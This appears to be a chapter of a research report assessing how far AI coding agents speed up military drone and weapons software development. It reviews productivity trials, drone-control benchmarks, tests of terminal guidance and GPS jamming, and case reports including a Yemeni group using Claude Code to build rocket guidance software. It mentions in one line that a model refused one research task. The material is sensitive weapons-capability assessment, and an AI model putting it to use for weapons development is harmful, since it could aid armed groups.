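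Microsoft's engineers already had an older AI assistant in their code editors, so the 24 percent is roughly what the newer AI agents added. That comparison is more relevant to the question of a military lead than any comparison with working by hand. Part of the gain may still reflect differences between early adopters and other engineers. As a check, the team repeated the calculation as if the agents had arrived in October 2025 and found almost no effect. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells such tools.

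Murphy-Hill and colleagues also found that engineers who used only Copilot CLI merged 25 percent more in weeks when they used it, compared with 11 percent more for those who used only Claude Code. Yet developers elsewhere generally rated Claude Code higher for this kind of work. The researchers suggest that people may have used the two tools for different jobs, or that Copilot CLI, made by a Microsoft subsidiary, suited Microsoft's way of working. If the second explanation is right, a defence contractor could lose much of the benefit of a better model by integrating it poorly with its own systems.

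AI also increases the amount of code written more than the amount of software released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autonomous agents raised the number of saved code changes by a cumulative 180 percent, but their effect on releases was much smaller. App stores showed a moderate rise in new apps and no rise in total use. The researchers attribute the smaller effect to steps that still depend on people, an example of Amdahl's law.

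Anthropic reported an even larger increase, with its staff merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have at least doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagree.

In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, a randomised trial from September 2026, product designers and managers finished their tasks about 20 percent sooner with Figma Make, which produces designs from written requests. This suggests that gains of this size are not limited to programmers, though designing an app screen is very different from programming a drone.

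### Project Fetch

The trial closest to drone development used a robot dog. In August 2025, Anthropic randomly split eight of its own researchers and engineers, none with much experience of robots, into two teams. Each team had a day to make the robot fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, whose best version was then Opus 4.1, while the other worked without it but could use the internet.

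Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) divided the day into three stages. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's handheld controller to get used to it. Then they had to connect their own laptops to its camera and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), write a program to steer it, and use the program to bring back the ball. In the last stage, the robot had to find and fetch the ball by itself. This required software to track the robot's position and detect the ball, so the teams were building simple versions of several layers of a drone's autonomy stack.

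The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the four programming tasks that both teams completed, the team with Claude took 181 minutes and the other team took 361.

Claude helped most with connecting to the hardware. There were several ways to connect, and some of the advice online was wrong. The team without Claude believed a false claim and gave up on the easiest method. They were still stuck at lunch, and the organisers eventually gave them a hint, which may have narrowed the measured gap between the teams. They got usable lidar data only near the end of the day.

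Once connected to the camera, the team without Claude wrote its steering program faster, but that program supplied only occasional still pictures, while the other team's showed live video. The team without Claude was also faster at tracking the robot's position. The team with Claude had nearly solved this in about the same time, but its plot came out with the coordinates flipped. It tried a different approach, which failed, before returning to fix the bug. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code over the day, some of it for side projects.

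By evening the team's robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not bring it back. The team had trained its detector to look for a green ball, which worked until somebody put the ball on green artificial grass. Developers of military detectors face a much harder version of this problem when vehicles are camouflaged.

Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment was very small, with only two teams working for one day. Each team had four people, so one false claim on a website could account for much of the difference. The participants also used Claude every day at work, and those who had to work without it said their coding felt rustier than it used to. People accustomed to working without AI would probably have coped better, and people new to Claude would have gained less from it. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing.

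In June, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) reported a second phase of *Project Fetch*, this time with no human team. Claude Opus 4.7 attempted the programming tasks three times. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction, approved commands and told the model when to start the next task.

| | Team without Claude (2025) | Team with Claude (2025) | Opus 4.7 alone (2026, average time) |
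|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams completed | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| Those four plus one that only the team with Claude completed | Not completed | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

The human times all come from the year before, and nobody tested a new team with Opus 4.7 or a rival's model. The result therefore shows how quickly the model does these tasks, but not how much it would help an experienced robotics engineer who already knows how to connect a sensor.

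Even so, it is directly relevant to fitting an autonomy module to a new drone, which can take a Ukrainian maker up to a month. Part of that work is writing software that exchanges data with unfamiliar hardware, a task Opus 4.7 did in minutes.

Opus 4.7 chose an outdated detection algorithm but worked around its weaknesses. It still could not fetch the beach ball. The robot got behind the ball and knocked it towards the starting point, but without enough control. People steering by hand managed this after some practice, because they could see the ball drifting and correct the next push. Ilie and colleagues add that a coworker with more robotics experience wrote a program that fetched the ball, and that none of the tasks tested low-level control of the robot's movements. Keeping a fast drone on a moving target also depends on repeated correction, so the failure is relevant to military drones.

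### Choosing the next experiment

Training a detector involves writing code and also deciding what to try next, such as more winter images, a larger network, or a different way of cropping the picture. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set out to measure skill at these decisions separately from coding. They call this skill experimental research taste.

The researchers wrote eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or adapting an existing model to a new purpose. In each task, the model under test described an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the program, ran it and reported the result, and the model then decided what to do next. Human experts worked through the same agent, so neither side gained from being better at programming. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful Nvidia data-centre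 chip, within a limit of 120 hours overall.

The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read about the field for four to sixteen hours beforehand. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard.

The main measure compares how much computing an expert and a model need to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours of computing and the model needs 20, the ratio is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the eight tasks, but rescoring everyone on the other seven barely changed the result. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

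This doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 produced results 2.3 times as good. Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of the final result separately and found that it has doubled about every 15 months, while efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. None of the 540 submissions the team classified contained a truly new component. That may matter little for a detector, which can be improved a good deal by combining known methods.

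Training a detector follows the same basic loop as a TasteVal task. Some of the tasks involve images, but it is unclear whether any involves detecting objects, because Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models cannot train on them. If the factor of 2.3 did carry over, a team that used to need 40 hours of training runs on one chip would need about 17, saving roughly a day. By comparison, recording a new type of drone for the acoustic system Zvook takes about a week.

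TasteVal also gives the model a reliable score, which military developers often lack, because the practice data come from the same source as the final test. When an enemy has just changed its camouflage, old test images no longer represent what the drone will see. Jaffe and Sherburn tested a similar situation by withholding the scoring method and practice data on four tasks. The efficiency of Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the experts had kept their scores. Opus 5.0 often made up for the missing data by building its own test from public datasets, but there is no comparable public supply of recent thermal footage from the front.

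Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point. A developer who trusted its conclusions could send a military unit a new detector that had scored better in testing only by chance.

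TasteVal allows a comparison between models in the role of researcher. Opus 4.8 scored 0.84, Fable 5.1 about 1.7 and Opus 5.5 2.3. The intervals are wide, and Jaffe and Sherburn trust the overall trend more than any one model's score. If the trend is right, a team using a model from three months earlier would need about twice as much computing time to reach the same result. That is a much larger disadvantage than any found in the studies of ordinary coding, though a team with more time or more chips could partly make up for it.

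For a small drone company, money may be a tighter limit than computing time. METR (2026) proposes comparing people and AI agents by budget to find the spending level above which people are better value. Its example is a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where each further 1 percent improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. The results for agents are preliminary.

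### Secret code, rare languages and small chips

Defence engineers often work under conditions that most of these experiments left out. Their code may be secret, which can rule out commercial models, and it may use tools that hardly appear in public training data. It also has to run on time on a small chip while the aircraft is moving.

*Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026), a study of industrial robot programmers, comes closest to the first two conditions. The researchers worked with AKE Technologies, which programs factory robots in RAPID, a language specific to ABB robots. AKE's customers do not allow their code on outside servers, so the researchers ran an open-weight model, GPT-OSS 120B, on a single chip on the company's premises. Four engineers with at least seven years' experience did six kinds of everyday task, half with the agent and half without, and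 repeated the exercise eight weeks later with the halves swapped.

They finished 4 of 21 tasks in time with the agent and 14 of 21 without it. The team's leader also gave the solutions made with the agent lower marks for whether they worked. The agent did comparably well only on highly repetitive code, where an engineer could specify exactly what was needed and only the typing remained.

Some of the trouble came from how the engineers used the agent. They asked it to make every change, even adding a comma, and in long conversations it drifted away from correct solutions. It could read the code but could not see the simulated robot, which engineers normally watch to check a movement. On the second day, only the engineer with the most AI experience finished a task with the agent. Even so, the engineers still wanted to use AI, with a rating that stayed high at 4.33 out of 5, while their agreement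 that it improved their results fell to 1.67.

Fares and Herbold call this a case study, not a controlled experiment. One engineer missed the second day, the researchers changed the agent's set-up between the two days, and the team leader knew which solutions had involved AI. GPT-OSS 120B was also well short of the frontier, and the study did not compare it with a stronger model on the same premises. Such a model might have done much better, and if so, the difference would directly measure the value of privileged access.

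Drone software varies widely in how closely it resembles AKE's. A model's training data probably includes plenty of the PX4 autopilot's public code, and a navigation program built on PX4 may be closer to Project Fetch. Software for a secret seeker or a military radio is more like RAPID, or worse.

The effect of small chips and strict timing is mostly guesswork. TasteVal's experiments ran on a chip far too large for a small drone, and the detector that performs best there may be too slow on a Jetson. An agent connected to the drone's chip could at least measure the detector's speed and try again. Timing faults in flight control are harder to catch, because a program can pass thousands of tests and still respond too late in a gust of wind. Project Fetch used real hardware, but its hardware was a robot dog, which, unlike a fixed-wing drone, can stop and wait for its next command.

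None of these experiments involved military software. It is unclear whether anyone has run one that did, since an armed force or contractor would have good reason to keep the results secret. A useful trial would give two groups of engineers with security clearances the same classified code and the same chip it must run on. One group would use a frontier model and the other the best open-weight model.

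## Benchmarks that ask AI agents to write drone software

Controlled trials are slow and expensive, and a growing number of developers refuse to work without AI. Benchmarks avoid both problems because they need no human participants. Researchers give an AI agent a task and a scoring rule, let it work alone, and then give the same task to the next model. The scores allow a direct comparison between the best model and weaker ones, which few of the trials offered. They don't measure uplift, since a model that fails alone may still be very useful to an engineer who can spot its mistakes.

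Two of these benchmarks have nearly the same name. Josh Holder, an aerospace autonomy engineer, built DroneBench in early 2026 to test whether models can write the software that keeps a drone stable and on course. Andon Labs released Drone-Bench that summer, with tasks that together amount to finding and following a person inside an office.

### Holder's DroneBench

Holder tested the classical part of the autonomy stack, the methods engineers used long before neural networks became common. Holder expects most drones to keep using these methods, with AI models writing the code instead of people. Each agent could edit a file, run Python programs to test it, and submit it for scoring. The agent received a general description of the requirements but not the scoring program.

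| Task | What the agent had to produce | Main criteria | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| System identification | A controller for an unknown system, which the agent could only learn about by experimenting on it | Get most of the way to a requested setting in 1.25 seconds, overshoot by less than a quarter, settle within 2.5 seconds, and hold the setting against a steady disturbance | 15 attempts, 7.5 minutes |
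| Estimation | A program that works out a drone's position and speed from infrequent GPS and motion-sensor readings | Typical errors below 1 metre and 0.5 metres per second, with reasonable tracking when either sensor drops out for a while | 15 attempts, 7.5 minutes |
| End-to-end control | A controller that flies a simulated drone from one place to another | Stop within 10 centimetres of three targets without turning too violently, even if the drone's weight and motor strength are off by 10 percent | 25 attempts, 10 minutes |
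| Fine-tuning | A model that looks at a picture of an arrow and gives the direction to fly | For full credit, at least 95 percent of answers on the correct side, and an average error of no more than about 45 degrees | 30 attempts, 3 hours |

The fourth task involves a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes in an image and an instruction in words and outputs a movement. Agents had to turn an existing image-and-text model into one of these and run the training themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 earned full credit. Holder ran this task only once per model because of the cost. He also made it easier than real work by supplying clear arrows and a program that produced unlimited labelled pictures.

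Claude's overall success rate rose from about 20 to about 60 percent in three months. The older models knew the relevant theory, but on the estimation task they typically made one or two serious coding mistakes and never found them. On system identification, Sonnet 4.5 tried settings one at a time, more or less at random, while the 4.6 generation hypothesized what kind of system it was dealing with and searched systematically from there. Holder thinks the remaining failures came from losing track of the work during long tasks, a weakness that tends to shrink with each new model.

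Holder also solved all the problems by hand, and most took an hour or two. METR's research on how model success falls with task length implies a pass rate nearer 80 percent for tasks that long, so the models were somewhat worse at drone control than at ordinary software. Holder attributes this to the training data, because most website code is public, but much of the code that controls aircraft is in the repositories of firms such as Lockheed Martin, under American arms-export rules, and AI developers can't collect it.

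That explanation is plausible, though Holder did not test it, and the tight time limits may also have lowered the scores. If the explanation is right, a contractor that could train a frontier model on its own archive would gain an advantage that neither its rivals nor the public could easily copy. But Holder considers the estimation task both well covered by public code and representative of much of what a drone needs.

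Holder spent an hour or two on each problem, which also limits the value of a perfect score. A state with competent control engineers would save a few hours per problem, while a small group without any would gain a skill it lacked. Holder doubts that the barrier was ever high, even for such a group. The knowledge amounts to a few hundred lines of well-documented code, and a determined person could have managed it in 2022.

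### Andon Labs' Drone-Bench

Andon Labs developed its benchmark alongside Project Pilot, a series of real drone flights it ran with Anthropic. The aircraft was a consumer model that cost about $100, according to OODA Loop's *AI wrote the code to make a $100 drone stalk a person*. The drone had to use a reference photo to find a particular person in an office and then follow them.

Andon Labs split this into five sub-tasks. In Reconstruct, the agent writes software that turns videos of the office into a three-dimensional model and then a flat map of obstacles. Localize matches the drone's current view to a place on the map. Navigate plans a path between rooms and flies it, correcting for imprecise movement. Detect picks out the right person in the video, and Follow keeps that person in the centre of the picture at a steady distance. Andon Labs reproduced each sub-task in software, so it could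 run every model many times without setting up a flight.

People at Andon Labs set the pass mark by writing their own solution to each sub-task with the help of coding agents. They then combined the solutions and completed the whole mission on the real drone. They were AI experts but not full-time roboticists, and a specialist in indoor navigation might well have set a higher pass mark. Anthropic cautions that their results don't show the least that people can do alone or the most that people and AI can do together.

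The company tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, starting with GPT-4o. Newer models generally got further on every sub-task. Claude Fable 5 did best. Its best runs matched or beat the pass mark on four of the five sub-tasks, and its average run did so on three. On Reconstruct, it reached about 47 percent of the pass mark.

Across the models, average performance trailed the best runs by about six months. The best run is a fair guide for engineers who can test the programs and keep a good one. The average is more relevant to someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised or cannot reliably tell a good program from a bad one.

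Fable 5 then attempted the whole mission on the real drone. It detected and followed the person noticeably better than the reference software had. But the errors in its map carried over into Localize and Navigate, and the drone flew at a wall that the software had recorded as a doorway. The drone never got from one room to another by itself.

Anthropic predicted that the full mission would suddenly come within reach once a model could do the mapping. Soon afterwards, in September, Bloj (2026) reported in *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had become the first model to pass the benchmark. If the earlier pattern holds, it will be some months before models pass it consistently.

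Another Andon Labs test, *Blueprint-Bench 2*, measures the skill that had been missing in more detail. Agents draw the floor plans of 50 apartments, each from about 20 photos. A random drawing scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586, the same as the human result. Astra came fourth among the 34 models listed and Fable 5 seventh. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, ranked twentieth, directly behind Claude Opus 5 and ahead of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the score measures how well the drawing shows which rooms connect, and a plan can get that right while misplacing a doorway by half a metre.

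The agents' weakness at mapping probably mattered less to real developers than the scores suggest. Drone-Bench required the agent to produce a map from videos already filmed inside the building, and a military drone would seldom have such footage. The open-source Norwegian autonomy stack from the first chapter builds its map during the flight. An engineer could have used such software and asked the model to write only the parts it was good at.

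### Benchmarks in which the model flies the drone

In both of these benchmarks, the model finishes its work before take-off. A different group of researchers has the model fly the drone, using each picture from the drone's camera to choose the next movement.

In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) at NAVER Cloud, part of a South Korean internet company, call their version DroneCATS. At each step the model could fly towards a point in the picture, turn, pause to plan, or signal that it had arrived. An episode counted as a success only if the drone was close to the right object, with the object in view, when the model signalled arrival. Ten models each flew 80 simulated episodes twice. The object moved in half of the episodes, though only at 0.3 metres per second outdoors, roughly a quarter of walking pace.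 Several models then flew a small DJI Tello drone in a real room.

| Model | Typical delay per decision | Simulation, still object | Simulation, moving object | Real drone, still object | Real drone, moving object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 3.5 seconds | 78% | 51% | 90% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9 seconds | 53% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 1.4 seconds | 46% | 64% | Not flown | Not flown |
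| Small model trained for this task | 0.6 seconds | 35% | 28% | 60% | 50% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash performed best when nothing moved. On the real drone, where the video and command links added more delay to every step, it lost the moving object every time. GPT-5 was worse at reaching still objects but decided more quickly, and it had the best results in simulation when the drone had to find a moving object and then follow it. Each real-world percentage comes from only ten flights, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the team found the same effect of delay in simulation.

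The small model in the last row has about two billion parameters and would fit in the memory of one of Nvidia's larger Jetson chips. Before its extra training, it scored zero because it never reported that it had arrived. Afterwards, it beat both frontier models on the real drone. Small open models often reached the object but failed to report it. Qwen3.5-9B got close enough in 63 percent of its runs but succeeded in only 21 percent, because it did not follow its instructions for finishing.

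Park and colleagues also had models control four drones at once. Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in half the episodes when it steered all four itself, and in 93 percent when it gave written orders to four copies of a faster model, each flying one drone. The group made about eight moves a minute under the first arrangement and 29 under the second. Frontier models seem much better at deciding where drones should go than at flying them there.

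MissionBench limits the number of steps rather than the time each one takes, so delay was not the main difficulty. *Zero-Shot Mission-Level Evaluation for Aerial MLLM Agents* (Navaratnarajah, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single instruction, such as reading a car's number plate, inspecting a burning ship, delivering a package next to a tent or following a road, and left them to work out the rest. The benchmark has 120 missions, 30 of which were used for the main comparison of 22 models.

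Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 34.8 percent, while people flying with a keyboard completed 84.4 percent. Some of that gap comes from models having to fly one picture and one command at a time, but two people tested under the same restrictions still completed 70 percent. The human figures come from five people in all.

Some models reported the mission finished after a few steps, while still far from the target. Others circled a landmark until they ran out of moves, or reached the right spot and then misidentified a rhinoceros as an elephant. GPT-5.4 covered almost half the distance to its targets on average but completed only 2 percent of the missions. Navaratnarajah and colleagues also tested how well each model could locate an object and judge its distance in a single picture, but the results only loosely predicted its success in flight. A model can do reasonably well on single pictures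 and still fail to turn a series of views into a sensible series of movements.

Newer models have since overtaken most of the leading models in MissionBench and several in DroneCATS, so neither set of scores should be taken as the current limit. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint a copy of a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, with very good results by the fifth try. Unlike a vehicle on a road, however, a canvas stays still while the model works out the next brushstroke.

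### Why writing a controller is easier than being one

Claude Opus 4.6 did much better at writing drone software than at flying a drone, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. In Holder's benchmark, it wrote working controllers and trained a small pilot model with full marks. In MissionBench, where it flew the drone itself, it completed 3.3 percent of the missions, while Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model of modest size, completed 26.7 percent.

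Time accounts for much of the difference. It hardly matters whether a model takes ten minutes or ten hours to write a controller, because the finished program runs by itself, many times a second, on a cheap chip. A model that steers the drone directly has to produce an answer before the drone can do anything new. At the pace of Gemini 3.7 Flash in DroneCATS, a drone flying at 20 metres per second would travel 70 metres between decisions. *I gave Claude a $100 drone and some instructions* (Gorpynich, 5 December 2026) describes a hobbyist's test in which Claude flew a Tello directly. A message took 51 milliseconds to reach the drone and return, while a frontier model needs seconds to choose a movement. Gorpynich concludes that a model would have to run at least partly on the drone, where every extra gram and watt shortens the flight.

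Mistakes are also easier to correct when a model is writing software than when it is flying the drone. In one of its Drone-Bench runs, Fable 5 built a rough copy of the test environment, tried its program there, and fixed several simple bugs before using up an official attempt. A model flying the drone can't test its decisions first. If it misjudges a distance, the drone ends up in the wrong place, and the model has to make its next decision from there.

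A model that writes code can also use existing methods. Anthropic points out that known algorithms exist for each of the five sub-tasks in Drone-Bench, so the model has to choose suitable ones, adapt them and make them work together. The program then calculates the geometry that a model flying the drone directly would have to judge by eye, which is where general-purpose models have been weakest. Writing code still requires some spatial understanding, as the wall in Andon Labs' office showed.

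A reader on the forum LessWrong asked why Drone-Bench did not let models look around and move. Andon Labs replied that it had tried this, but that giving commands one at a time, such as flying three metres forward or turning 25 degrees, was far too slow for following a person, and that the models were "really bad at this".

As a middle course, a frontier model can help train a small, fast model that then flies the drone on its own. Holder's fourth task and the small model in DroneCATS both point to this approach. In Holder's test, an agent trained such a model alone in at most three hours, but the problem was very simple.

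### Wind, jamming and camouflage

Almost everything described so far took place in calm air, with accurate sensors and no deliberate interference. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) partly fills this gap. Published in September, it reports simulated tests in which models wrote flight software for a small quadcopter under wind and sensor noise, and had a fixed number of practice flights to improve it. One test covered terminal guidance towards a vehicle, and another covered the release of a payload near a target. The table omits Mythos 5, whose results were mostly close to those of Mythos Preview.

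| Share of simulated flights that succeeded | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, parked vehicle in bright colours | 80% | 70% | 15% | 5% |
| Guidance, vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Guidance, vehicle in dull colours | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Release, fixed target | Nearly 100% | 92% | 83% | 92% |
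| Release, moving target | 76% | 77% | 53% | Missed most |
| Release, weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | Almost none | Almost none |

The gap between the best model and the open-weight one depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. Every model did well on the easiest release test, so a team using Kimi K3 would have been at little disadvantage. No model succeeded consistently on the hardest guidance tests, where the vehicle was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys, so access to Opus 5 would have helped little. Privileged access made the most difference on tasks of intermediate difficulty, and which tasks those are will change as models improve.

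The percentages are less precise than they look. For each guidance setting, a model made five separate efforts of twelve flights. Flights in the same effort largely shared the same code, so one good or bad idea could shift the result by many points. The guidance score also counts flights made while the model was still improving its program, so a low score may mean that the model found a solution late, and its final software could be better than its average score suggests.

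A third test covered GPS interference. With a clean signal, software from every model except Sonnet 5 could fly a route and stop within a metre or two of the end. When the signal disappeared on the final approach, Opus 5's software typically finished 15 to 20 metres away, and about a third of its flights ended within five metres. Software from Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 missed by well over 100 metres. All the models failed to some degree when a false signal drifted away slowly, and none solved the hardest version. Both armies in Ukraine routinely use jamming and false signals, so the frontier models' lead on the milder version is relevant, but none of them produced software in this test that could be trusted there.

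Anthropic considers these scores a lower bound because the models had no internet access, no complete ready-made software and no engineer reading the flight data. It also acknowledges that the simulated images were far simpler than real ones and that nothing replaces tests on hardware. Some drones already carry a separate module that tracks the target, which would remove the most common cause of failure in the harder guidance tests. A state that can buy such a module has less reason to use a model to write equivalent software.

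Speed remains largely untested. The drones in Drone-Bench flew slowly, and DroneCATS capped its simulated drone at 1.2 metres per second. Autonomous drones can fly faster than that. In October, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reported that an autonomous aircraft had won a major race against three former human world champions. That system was built to race, and none of the benchmarks in this section tested whether a general-purpose model could write comparable software.

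The tests have also covered little ground outdoors. Drone-Bench used one office with a handful of people. Half the missions in MissionBench were shorter than about 93 metres, and its simulator had no moving obstacles and no opponent. Specialists have gone further with real aircraft. TechSpot's *Watch this autonomous drone chase a person through a forest without GPS* (2026) describes a 44-second video from a laboratory at Purdue University, in which a quadcopter chases a runner through trees without a map or a link to a data centre. A comparable test for AI agents would give each model the same aircraft and stretch of forest, and count how many weeks of flying it needed before its software could chase a runner reliably in rain.

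## Case reports of people and armed groups building with AI assistants

Unlike benchmarks, which test a model by itself, case reports describe what particular people built with one, what they already knew, what equipment they had and where they got stuck. They can reveal obstacles that a simulator leaves out, such as a wire in the wrong place, and they cover people who would never join a trial, including weapons developers. They can't measure uplift, because nobody gave the same job to a similar team without AI.

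In the public cases, the people who got furthest already understood their hardware and needed software for it.

### A control station written by AI

Peter Burke, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Irvine, asked AI to write a ground control station, the program a pilot uses to see a drone on a map and send it orders, such as taking off, flying to a chosen point or returning home. Burke and his students had already written a similar program, Cloudstation, by hand over four years. *Robot builds a robot's brain* (Burke, 2025) reports that AI models wrote all of the new program's roughly 10,000 lines of code.

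The new program ran as a website on a tiny computer aboard the drone, so the pilot needed only a web browser. It left flight control to ArduPilot, a free autopilot, and had no computer vision. Burke thought the models of summer 2025 could not rewrite ArduPilot, which has about a million lines of code.

| Tool | Hours of human work (Burke's estimates) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in a web browser | 16 | The page loaded, but the program was not ready for a flight |
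| Gemini 2.5 in a web browser | 30 | Partly working, with one test flight |
| Cursor, a code editor with AI built in | 30 | First fully successful flight |
| Windsurf, a rival editor | 30 | More functions, but the take-off command failed in a test flight |
| Final fixes | 8 | Version 2.0 worked on the bench and in the air |

Burke's first attempt ended when his conversation with Claude reached its maximum length. He gave up until Google released Gemini 2.5, which could take in five times as much text. Code editors also helped because they let a model work on many files at once. The models still struggled to add a box where the pilot could type in a drone's network address, because they lost track of how one part of the program affected the others. When Burke asked them to break the program into smaller files, they introduced new bugs. He concluded that 10,000 lines was about the most that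 models of the time could manage. But a few months later, in Project Fetch, the team with Claude wrote slightly more than 10,000 lines in one day, though some of it was for side projects.

Burke estimates that the AI-written version took roughly 100 hours of human work and Cloudstation roughly 2,000, a factor of 20. The paper's abstract describes the difference as "orders of magnitude", which is more than these estimates support. The stages in the table add up to 114 hours for the AI-written version. For Cloudstation, Burke assumed that ten students each worked nine hours a week for two ten-week terms, then added a week or two of his own time, for a total of a little under 1,900 hours. These totals give a factor of about 16.

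Some of that difference was not due to AI. The students were learning as they worked, while Burke had years of experience with the first system when he started the second. He knew which functions to ask for and could tell when one didn't work properly. Cloudstation also had user logins and a database meant for fleets of drones, while the AI-written program handled one drone. A fairer comparison would be with an equally experienced engineer doing the same job without AI.

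METR's first trial, which used some of the same Claude models, found a slowdown, but both results can be right. Burke was starting a new program, while METR's developers were changing large, mature ones. METR also timed its tasks, whereas Burke estimated his hours afterwards. Estimation errors as large as those METR found among its developers could not produce a sixteenfold difference, but the differences between the projects might explain much of it.

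Burke spent much of his time waiting for the models to respond. He thinks he would have needed only a quarter to half as much time if they had answered instantly, so faster models would have helped him even without writing better code.

In the last flights, the drone took off, flew to a point on the map and came back without any use of the backup radio controller. Burke tested the connection only up to 100 metres. Because nobody had checked the code, he flew over a large empty field, kept the manual controller at hand and set a boundary the drone was not supposed to cross. He regards testing AI-written code as an unsolved problem, particularly for flights over people or out of the pilot's sight.

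### Two beginners

Joshua Lynch, a US Air Force cadet who had never programmed before, spent three months working on an application with the paid versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works mainly for the US military. He wanted it to help his kind of tactical team recognise targets, collect intelligence, manage communications and carry out autonomous strikes. Laura Niss, a researcher at the laboratory, supervised him.

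Lynch finished with a program that analyses tactical maps and drafts mission-planning documents. He dropped the battlefield functions, partly because the models could not produce them and partly because he ran out of time. He spent most of the three months learning what the chatbots could not do and how to work around it. They often changed code he had not asked them to touch. Like Burke at the start, he worked mostly in a browser's chat window, and a cadet with one of today's coding agents would probably lose less time to these problems.

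The finished program had a more serious fault. Lynch believed it read documents on his own computer, but it sent them to a Gemini model for analysis. If he had used real mission plans, this would have put secret material on a commercial server. The program appeared to work as he expected, so he could have discovered the problem only by reading code he did not understand or by asking someone who did.

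The laboratory concludes that chatbots can help service members without technical training produce viable software. That conclusion is generous, since the project replaced its original aim with a much easier one and ended with an insecure prototype. Niss makes the more modest claim that such prototypes can help soldiers explain to engineers what they need. This could still save time in a weapons programme, since direct contact between soldiers and developers helped speed up Ukraine's.

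*AI helped me (almost) build a killer drone*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in August 2026, describes how freelance reporter Matt Smith tried to build an autonomous attack drone for a documentary. Unlike Lynch, Smith had to make something fly. The drone was to carry chalk instead of a weapon, and he asked four chatbots for advice on building it.

The hardware took months. He waited a month for a kit that never arrived, then bought dozens of separate parts. Wiring diagrams were wrong or did not exist. The chatbots could not detect that he had put one of a dozen wires in the wrong place. He paid several people for help, including a local expert to interpret the advice of a freelancer in Africa.

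After a day of work on the software, a small Jetson computer could recognise and track a certain type of moving target through a camera. In late July, after several crashes, Smith got the drone to fly under radio control and then sent it along a stored GPS route. It flew the route by itself and returned to within a few feet of its starting point, but hit the ground at full speed because it had not handled altitude properly.

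Smith describes the tracking working only on the ground, where the camera does not shake or tilt and the software does not have to steer. Good detectors are also free to download, so the result of a day's work may reflect what was already public as much as the chatbots' skill.

If the software took one day out of several months, a perfect AI programmer could have saved Smith only one day, which is an extreme case of Amdahl's law. But Smith made the job harder by building from parts, while Andon Labs and the Project Fetch teams started with factory-assembled machines. An armed group that builds first-person-view drones every week would not need a chatbot to find a loose wire, so software is a larger share of its remaining work.

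### The weapons cell in Yemen

The most significant cases come from an AI company's own records. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations the company found between December 2025 and August 2026. Six concerned conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four, people used Claude to develop weapons software. In the other two, they used it for procurement or for gathering intelligence on foreign weapons. None involved Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos class.

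The Yemen case involved a group in the north of the country. Anthropic does not link the group to any named organisation. The group was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a hoped-for range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider. These weapons need several of the same types of software as drones, including position estimation, flight control and terminal guidance.

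According to Anthropic, the cell used Claude Code in place of human software engineers. Claude adapted a freely available autopilot to the group's own flight computer, wrote and tuned control software, and ran flight simulations. The members ran several copies at once, assigning one to write code, another to do research, and a third to review the code.

The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, though it says it saw only part of the programme. On this evidence, the larger missiles were only an ambition. The rocket is the only one of the three projects that Anthropic reports reached a field test.

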